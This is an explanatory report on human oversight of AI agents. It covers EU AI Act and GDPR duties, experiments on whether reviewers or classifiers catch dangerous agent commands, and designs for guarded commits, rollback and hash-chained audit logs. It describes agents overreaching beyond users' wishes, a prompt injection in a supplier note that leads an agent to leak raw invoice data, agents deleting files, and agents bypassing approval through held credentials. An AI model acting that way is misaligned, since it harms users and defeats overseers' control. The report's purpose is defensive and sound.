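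There appears to be no publicly documented case of an autonomous AI agent causing a failure in a power, water or telecommunications control room. Amazon's December 2025 outage is probably the closest reported case, but it affected a tool for tracking cloud spending. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because few agents seem to have had control of these systems and utilities may not publish their near misses.

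### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and it has its own category for infrastructure. Point 2 of Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is as safety components in managing and operating

- critical digital infrastructure;
- road traffic;
- the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The term "safety components" in the EU AI Act excludes much of the AI that a utility might use. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, but excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so the Act does not cover an ordinary relay or require anyone to supervise each time it trips a circuit breaker.

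The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, narrowed the definition further. According to its introductory text, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation do not have one. An agent that schedules a water company's pumps to save electricity might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a wrong command from it could burst a main.

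For systems that qualify, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 14 | Provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
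| Article 26(2) | Deployer | The overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | The deployer must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official page with the amended text, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

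- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

An overseer with these abilities can stop a system but need not approve its actions first. Article 14 requires prior confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and allows exceptions to that requirement. A stop button is less useful in a waterworks than in an office, because stopping the agent is safe only if something else keeps the pumps running. The agencies' advice on fallback therefore matters even where the Act applies.

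Article 12 requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article explicitly requires a record of the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A grid operator's logs could therefore meet the article's explicit requirements without naming the person who approved a command. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for slow damage, such as corrosion from badly treated water, although the deployer must keep them longer if the system's purpose calls for it.

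None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI covered by EU product-safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its deadline can stay in use without meeting these duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a supplier can keep selling new units of an older design after the deadline.

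### When a score counts as the decision

People can also lose access to an essential service because software has classified them as bad customers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to such decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

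European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The European Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a credit score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

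The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, both companies might have avoided having to explain the decision, because a person was involved at the lender and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same reasoning could apply to an electricity supplier that refuses customers because of another company's score.

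The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. But this does not prove that nobody reviewed the applications, because a careful lender might independently agree with an accurate score. Better evidence would be whether the lender's staff had other information about the applicant and time to consider it.

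The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change Article 22. It was one part of a wider package that the European Commission had published on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Another part proposed new wording for Article 22, under which an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would make the contract exception easier to use, but people would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

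### Can people do what the rules ask of them?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that such rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. They tend to accept the software's mistakes or override its correct recommendations. He also argued that promising human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, and shifts responsibility for the harm from the people who chose the algorithm to the employee who operates it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

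Green would require an agency to show, before deploying an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. This order makes sense because the argument for deploying the system often depends on the overseer catching its mistakes.

Green's criticism applies less directly to a control room. He studied government decisions, many of which involve predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A grid operator can check much of the software's output against instruments within minutes, and often practises for emergencies in a simulator. But an agent may work too fast for anyone to follow, and long periods without errors can encourage the deference he describes.

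EU legislators anticipated part of this objection. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias, and Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, so a company cannot assign the job to whoever is on shift. The Act places these duties on companies rather than on the individual overseer, which partly addresses the concern about blame. An employer could still discipline an operator for missing an error that no one in that position would have caught.

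Overseers need training and authority, but these may not be enough if the screen leaves out what they need to know, as it did with the Revlon payment. The European Parliament and Council also weakened a separate duty in 2026. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now only have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. The training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems is stronger, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires a company to measure how many of the system's errors its overseers catch.

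## Do reviewers catch harmful actions? The experimental evidence

Anthropic has measured how often people catch dangerous commands when they oversee its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). In auto mode, which recent versions start in, a second language model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead and allows or blocks them. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

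### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes the experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approval did no damage.

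The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other two numbers are calculated by subtraction. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

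Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when that command appeared. If the timing was not random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

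In the earlier invented example, a $20 review broke even when it caught about 10.5% of errors. It would be worth paying for if it caught 17% of errors, but not if it caught 5%. A quick click costs much less than $20, so it would break even at a lower catch rate.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding her company's database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in this experiment, so neither catch rate can be weighed against wrongful blocks.

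Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that can run for hours without stopping to ask is a more attractive product. It makes both the classifier and the prompts that performed so badly in comparison, and it published the figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its subscription plans. In the same announcement, it claims that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes.

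Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions in each mode its systems flagged, so the percentages do not show how often either mode leads to harm.

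### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts without reading them, though it concedes that most requests are probably safe.

An approval rate alone cannot show whether reviewers catch harmful actions. Suppose that two users each approve 97% of 1,000 prompts, ten of which are harmful. One user reads every prompt and refuses all ten harmful ones, plus 20 others because she would rather do those steps differently. The other refuses 30 prompts at random and stops, on average, 0.3 of the ten harmful ones.

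Users' settings are better evidence that people avoid reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). So in many sessions, the classifier would not be replacing careful human review.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so a user who knows what she wants can judge it without working out what a shell command does. She probably also sees far fewer plans than prompts. But she may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% shows that users engage with plans but doesn't establish that they would notice a dangerous step. A sensible plan can also go wrong later if the agent meets an unforeseen problem,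 as at PocketOS, where the trouble began with a credential that did not work.

### Giving the reviewer more information

An approval prompt sometimes omits the fact that makes an action harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look right, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the data came from.

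The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them equally among four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, six on harmful requests and six on legitimate ones, for a total of 960.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
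| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their cumulative consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Every fact on the consequence screen was also on the log screen. The consequence screen connected the earlier steps to the pending one in a single statement, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the user's instructions.

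After statistical adjustment, people with the consequence screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people with the log. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also approved 1.7 points fewer legitimate requests (10.9 points fewer to 7.5 points more). Both intervals include zero, so it remains uncertain whether the consequence screen helps people catch harmful requests, and whether it makes them refuse noticeably more legitimate ones.

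Most of the improvement came from adding information, which cut approvals of harmful requests from 55.0% to 32.5%. Hossain and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for this larger drop. They also did not preregister their analyses, that is, publicly commit to them before collecting the data. Violations that depended on several linked steps stayed hard to see, and people approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests whether they had the log or the consequence screen.

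People also refused more legitimate requests as the screens showed more information. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong action loses $200,000 and a wrongful block costs $100, then by the earlier cost test, moving from the short description to the consequence screen prevents about $62 more in average losses per request and adds about $6 in wrongful blocks. The extra 17 seconds of reading costs much less than the difference of about $56.

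That calculation assumes people would perform equally well when only one request in 1,000 is harmful. Half the requests in the study were harmful, and volunteers who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. This may partly explain why they refused 45% of harmful requests even with the short description, while Anthropic's testers, who each saw only one, refused 13.6%. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to frequency alone.

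### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of approval prompts could instead set some permissions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study conducted in August with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

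One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the actions that a language model passed to them. The remaining 35 first wrote four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions.

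People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the actions they covered came back to people as prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically. People with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

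Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" as their rule for private information, though it would have been a good rule because none of the required actions needed any. The rules also didn't reliably save time. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but after Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, the saving was about 13 seconds, with an interval that included zero.

Not every approval of overreach was a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed, and another was buying a $12 travel insurance policy, which some people may have wanted. But people also approved actions they had earlier opposed. In 56 cases, someone who wrote rules had said before the task that the agent should never take a particular action, and was then asked to approve it. They did so in 24 of those cases.

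In the group with the model, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people approved 46% of them. A filter that detects every problem can still give limited protection if a person can approve the action anyway.

Yan initially assigned people to the three groups at random, then added participants only to the group with rules. The result was similar among those recruited before the change. However, the participants were earning $10 in a simulation and might guard their own messages and money more closely.

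### Damage reports and practitioners' accounts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm by the agent, and the rest covered demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. A language model helped label the reports, and the researchers checked its work.

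They concluded that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had switched approvals off. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do, and six cases involved both problems. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. In most of the 105 cases, then, the agent had permission to act without a warning, so the user had none to overlook.

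These reports cannot show how much prompts reduce damage. They cover 13 products over two years, people choose which incidents to report, and a user who reads a prompt and stops a bad deletion usually has nothing to report. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, but given these limits, the similar percentages don't show that switching prompts off makes no difference.

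Practitioners say they check some permission requests more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

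The researchers recruited survey participants through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on the subject. Of the respondents, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but nobody tested this by giving them a dangerous request. The survey can show which actions practitioners consider risky, but it doesn't measure how often they recognise a risky action when they see one.

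### The case for automated checks

The best argument for replacing routine human approval with a classifier is that people seldom read carefully what they approve. A classifier does not get tired, and it gives users less reason to switch off every check. It can also leave most work undisturbed. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. The company reports that auto mode later stopped one of its agents from deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of specialised processors.

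Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracked where data came from and blocked suspect actions without asking anyone. For one agent, the number of attacks that led to unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. But the monitor needed a complete record of the agent's steps, and when the researchers removed part of it, the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks.

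A good automated check can also make a human review no longer worth its cost. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong action loses $200,000, a classifier that catches 89% of errors leaves an average loss of $22 per action. An attentive reviewer who caught 80% of the remaining errors would prevent about $18 of that loss, but the review costs about $21. The review would be worth its cost if the possible loss were $2 million, or if one action in 100 were wrong. But Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of what the classifier missed, so a hurried reviewer would not help much even then.

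Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. That rate may be tolerable when a user can restore yesterday's version of a file, but it is much harder to accept if each miss deletes a live database and its backups.

Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than planted ones. In March the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Yan cites an independent test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated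 review also missed some actions that went too far.

Results from coding tests may transfer poorly to debt records and payments. A command to delete a database looks dangerous in itself, but a command to change a patient's balance from $0 to $3,000 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Checking it requires the patient's payment history and the insurer's decision. In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the data the agent had read. This made it harder for planted text to mislead the classifier, but a classifier built this way could not check the balance. Neither could a person shown only the command. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, had no time to look further.

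Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, even in auto mode. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user.

### Which requests people review well

The evidence best supports human review when requests are few, the reviewer can understand them, and they come with the facts needed to judge them. Users often push back on plans, and the volunteers who saw the original instructions and the agent's earlier steps approved fewer harmful requests. Someone reviewing dozens of shell commands in a row has none of these advantages. A billing clerk who approves three changes a day, with the payment history beside each one, may do much better than Anthropic's testers, but none of these studies tested anyone like that.

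These results do not establish a safe number of prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that 50 is too many, but even the early rate was so low that reducing the number would not be enough. A hospital reviewer with a short queue could still catch almost nothing if the screen shows only the proposed change.

The studies also do not show how well experienced staff detect rare errors in systems they know. An organisation could find out by adapting Anthropic's method, occasionally showing its reviewers harmful requests that are not connected to any real action and counting how many they refuse. It should also include unusual but legitimate requests, since a reviewer who learns to refuse anything unfamiliar would do well on a test containing only harmful ones.

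## How to build approvals, rollback and audit logs that work

People review best when they get few requests and the facts they need to judge them, but an agent can propose thousands of changes at once. Suppose a hospital's AI agent proposes sending 10,000 overdue accounts to a debt collection agency. Checking each account for ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours, while clicking "approve all" would take a second and catch no errors. The hospital needs a procedure between these extremes, and ordinary software has to enforce it rather than the agent's instructions.

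### From 10,000 accounts to one decision

A workable procedure could look like this (all the numbers are invented):

1. Software saves the agent's list, with each patient's balance and the reason for referral, in a place where the agent cannot change it.
2. A trial run produces the file for the collector without sending it. Staff see how many accounts it contains, how much money they add up to and what would change in each.
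3. Fixed rules remove accounts that must not go to collection yet, such as those with an open dispute, a pending insurance appeal or an unfinished legal waiting period. This removes 1,200 accounts and leaves 8,800.
4. Staff review every high-risk account, such as those with a very large balance or a recently refused insurance claim. There are 300 of these, and staff remove 20.
5. Staff check a random sample of 150 from the other 8,500.
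6. A manager approves the final list of 8,780 accounts. The approval includes the list's hash, a short code that software computes from the contents. Changing a single balance would change the hash.
7. The software sends a random first batch of 200 accounts and waits 30 days.
8. If even one of these accounts proves to be wrong, a stop rule blocks the next batch until a person has found the cause and restarts the process.
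9. The hospital can use a recall procedure, agreed with the collector in advance, to get accounts back.

Suppose 2% of the 8,500 lower-risk accounts are wrong because the agent treated some temporary insurance refusals as final. That would affect 170 patients. A random sample of 150 accounts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one of the wrong ones.

But the reviewer still has to notice the error. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong accounts they see has about a 91% chance of finding at least one in the sample. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the chance falls to about 34%.

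When reviewers find an error, they should look for its cause and not just remove the account from the list. The sample covers less than 2% of the accounts, so removing only the errors in it would leave nearly all of the 170 on the list. If the cause is a faulty rule, the hospital should correct the rule and start again with a new list.

The first batch limits the damage if the sample misses the problem. At a 2% error rate, about four of the 200 accounts would be wrong. But if only a quarter of wrongly referred patients complained within 30 days, there would be a 37% chance of no valid complaints, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the batch was correct.

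The manager should see the results of these checks beside the list. Bilal and colleagues propose giving reviewers a fixed bundle instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the proposed change, the conditions that must hold, the completed checks, the plan for a small first rollout, the triggers for reversing it, and links to the evidence. They offer this as a template and have not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

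### Guarded commits

Human approval is useless if the agent can act without it. When an engineer approves and applies a code change by hand, they usually use the same login for both. But an agent may hold the credential while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can apply the change without approval.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose taking the credential away from the agent. At the hospital, their design would work like this:

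1. At the start, a program fixes which version of the hospital's policy applies and which records of earlier decisions count.
2. Another program checks that every route to the transfer passes through the required approval.
3. The reviewer sees a saved copy of the evidence, then approves, edits or rejects the list.
4. The system stores the decision, the evidence and the list's hash in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
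5. The agent asks a separate component, the commit adapter, to send the file. Only the adapter holds the credential for the collector's system.
6. The adapter checks four conditions and refuses to send the file if any of them fails.

The conditions are:

- The required approval lies on the path that the process actually took. If large balances need a senior manager, a clerk's approval on the route for small ones doesn't count.
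- The reviewer decided under the policy version and records fixed at the start.
- The list is exactly the one the reviewer approved. If the reviewer edited it, the adapter accepts only the edited version.
- Any reuse or automation of a decision is valid. An earlier approval counts only if the new case matches the old one and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still good enough. A rule that skips human review must pass its own checks.

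Reusing a decision creates a new record that points to the original. Reuse would rarely be safe for the hospital, because balances change every month, so last month's approval covered different amounts.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea on 271,035 public traces of past work: 236,532 machine translations that people had reviewed, 33,056 code changes written by agents and 1,447 writing suggestions. They could reproduce the item's recorded hash in all 252,386 cases where the trace included the item itself. The test shows that such records can be built from real work, but not that guarded commits reduce accidents, because the researchers did not run the design in a live organisation or compare it with an existing approval system. None of the traces included proof of the reviewers' credentials.

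The records did help to explain one bad result. Reusing earlier decisions alone let the system skip 16.8% of reviews. Adding a rule that skipped review for supposedly low-risk translations raised that share to 25.0%, but it also doubled the share of all decisions that differed from the human reviewers', from 5.3% to 10.6%. The researchers could trace the increase to this rule because the ledger recorded which rule had applied to each translation. A hospital could use the same kind of record to find which automatic rules let wrong accounts through.

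The design fails if the agent has another way to reach the collector. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, so such an agent could bypass the adapter. The adapter also cannot verify that the decision was right. All four conditions still hold if the manager approves the list without reading it.

### When "approve" and "reject" don't control the action

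An approval system has to stop rejected actions and carry out approved ones. Deng, Lu and colleagues tested both in a November 2026 audit, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, at three places where a decision can get lost.

| Where the decision could get lost | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the next action | 293 of 300 tasks completed | 0 of 300 carried out |
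| The framework CrewAI resumes work after a pause | 336 of 672 actions never ran | 0 of 672 carried out |
| A public workflow follows the decision | All 59 acted | 4 of 59 acted anyway |

In the first test, three models handled simulated retail requests such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Some of the seven unfinished tasks had a reasonable explanation. In one, the model told the user about a price difference and asked again. In another, it cancelled one of two orders, then asked for approval it already had to cancel the second.

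CrewAI, which is software for building and running agents, saved the approvals correctly, but after a pause in certain branching processes it didn't put the approved step back in the queue. When the researchers fixed this code, all 672 actions ran. They had repeated 42 source tasks under many conditions, so the figure of one half describes this fault, not how often CrewAI fails in ordinary use.

Losing an approval can cause harm even though no action runs, because the lost action could be a correction. If the hospital's manager approves the recall of 200 wrongly referred accounts and the recall never runs, patients will go on getting demands while the records show that somebody dealt with the problem.

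The public workflows were built with n8n, a tool for connecting apps and automating tasks. Three of the four faulty ones never checked whether the person had chosen "approve" or "reject" before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection route, but that route wrote "Approved" in the status field. Deng and colleagues selected workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so 4 in 59 does not estimate the fault rate across all n8n workflows.

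An approval can also go out of date. In a banking test on Agno, another agent framework, the user approved a transfer on condition that a minimum reserve remained in the account. Before the transfer ran, another authorised payment went through and broke that condition. The transfer still ran in all four such tests with each of the three models.

Nobody had altered the transfer, so comparing hashes would have revealed nothing. Guarded commits might not have prevented the problem either, because they check the policy and records fixed at the start, and the balance changed later. The software also has to check the current balance immediately before sending the money.

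The hospital has the same problem if the manager approves the list on Tuesday and a patient pays on Wednesday. The software should run the exclusion rules again just before each batch. But removing that patient's account changes the list's hash, and an adapter that requires an exact match would block the whole batch. The approval should cover the list together with the exclusion rules, so that software may drop accounts but never add or alter them. It should also expire after a set time.

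### What each kind of rollback can undo

Organisations judge recovery by two measures. The recovery point is the latest moment to which they can restore the system, and it determines how much recent work they lose. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the system working again. Suppose the hospital backs up its billing database at 2 a.m., loses it at 5 p.m. and needs four hours to restore it. The recovery point is 2 a.m. and the recovery time is four hours, so billing resumes at 9 p.m. without the 15 hours of entries made after the backup. The backup also has to survive the accident, which PocketOS's attached backups did not.

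| Type of rollback | How it works | Hospital example | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database transaction | Groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do | If the software crashes after marking 90 of 200 accounts as sent, the database cancels all 90 changes | Changes that have already taken effect, or anything outside the database |
| Snapshot | Restores a saved copy | The billing records return to last night's version | Effects outside the database; it also erases correct entries made since the copy |
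| Point-in-time recovery | Restores an older copy, then repeats the recorded changes up to a chosen moment | The records return to 10:01, a minute before a bad update | Effects outside the database; it also erases correct entries made after 10:01 |
| Delayed deletion | Hides an item and erases it only after a waiting period | Staff can restore a deleted account for 30 days | Mistakes other than deletion, or a deletion noticed too late |
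| Compensating action | Offsets the first action with a new one | The hospital refunds a patient who paid a wrong bill | Interest she paid on a loan, or the distress the demand caused |

None of these can take back a letter that a patient has read or make a debt collector's staff forget her medical debt. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have saved the complete earlier state, whoever restores it must already have permission, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version.

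They sort agents' actions into five classes, from those with no effect to irreversible ones, and put any intended disclosure to outsiders in the irreversible class. By that standard, referring an account to a collector is irreversible even if the hospital can recall it the next day, because a recall stops the collection but doesn't undo the disclosure. The hospital should therefore limit what it discloses. The collector needs the patient's address and balance but probably not her diagnosis.

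Waghmare and Sufi also tested several ways to undo changes. In one test, a database tool finalised an update before it reported back, so a rollback command had nothing left to cancel. In another, restoring a saved copy of a file always erased a colleague's later edit. Merging the versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve the conflict if both edits had changed the same line.

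For the same reason, the hospital should correct 200 referrals by changing each affected account's status back rather than restoring its whole billing database. This works as long as nobody has changed that status since.

A compensating action needs more planning because somebody has to design it for each kind of mistake. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, an agent system that prepares these actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. For the hospital, reverse order means that the collector stops its calls and letters, then returns the accounts, and the hospital changes the accounts' status last. If the hospital changed the status first, its records would look correct while the calls continued.

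The recall procedure should require the collector to stop contacting patients the same day, delete its copies and list every letter, call and payment. The hospital then refunds the payments and writes to the patients to explain the mistake. The contract should also forbid the collector to report any of these debts to a credit bureau during the first weeks.

It is better to delay outside effects than to compensate for them. *Atomix* (2026) proposes software that holds back an agent's irreversible actions until the whole task is ready to be finalized. The hospital could more simply keep each file in an outbox for 24 hours, during which anyone in the billing office can cancel it. Such protections still seem to be rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

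### What belongs in an audit log

Suppose a patient complains that the hospital sent her account to collection after she had paid. The log should let an investigator find out whether she is right, who approved the referral and what that person knew. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a copy of a security control from the US standards agency NIST, requires a record of what type of event happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. This would show that an agent sent her account at 10:02, but not why it did so or with whose approval. A more useful entry would have these fields:

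| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and system | 14 October, 10:02:15, billing system |
| Who acted | The billing agent, under its own identity, and the employee who gave it the task |
| Exact action | Sent a named batch of 200 accounts to a named collector |
| Earlier state | Each account's previous status and balance |
| Evidence | The payment records and insurers' decisions used, and the version of the exclusion rules |
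| Approval | Who approved what, when, until when, and the hash of the approved list |
| Outcome | The collector accepted 200 accounts |
| Reference number | The same number in the approval record and on the collector's receipt |

An approval record is only as reliable as the system that writes it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a click in the agent's own chat window from an approval that a separate authorisation system records. The agent's software records the click, so that record may be false if the software is faulty or an attacker controls it. Neither kind of record shows whether the person understood what they were approving.

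The log also has to resist tampering. Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones, so a correction becomes a new entry. Hash chaining makes changes detectable even if somebody gets around that restriction. The software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

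| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software saved the agent's list of 10,000 accounts | None | 4a1 |
| 2 | The manager approved the final list of 8,780 accounts | 4a1 | c07 |
| 3 | The adapter sent 200 accounts to the collector | c07 | 9e2 |

If somebody changes 8,780 to 10,000 in entry 2 to make it look as if the manager approved the whole list, the hash of entry 2 changes, perhaps to 5b8. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, c07, so a check finds the mismatch.

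Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate entry 3 too, replacing 9e2 with a new hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed permission system for agents, therefore lets its operators store the latest hash somewhere else. If the hospital's auditor has a copy of 9e2, they can detect the rewritten chain. Without a copy, outsiders have to trust the hospital. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs that an organisation runs for itself.

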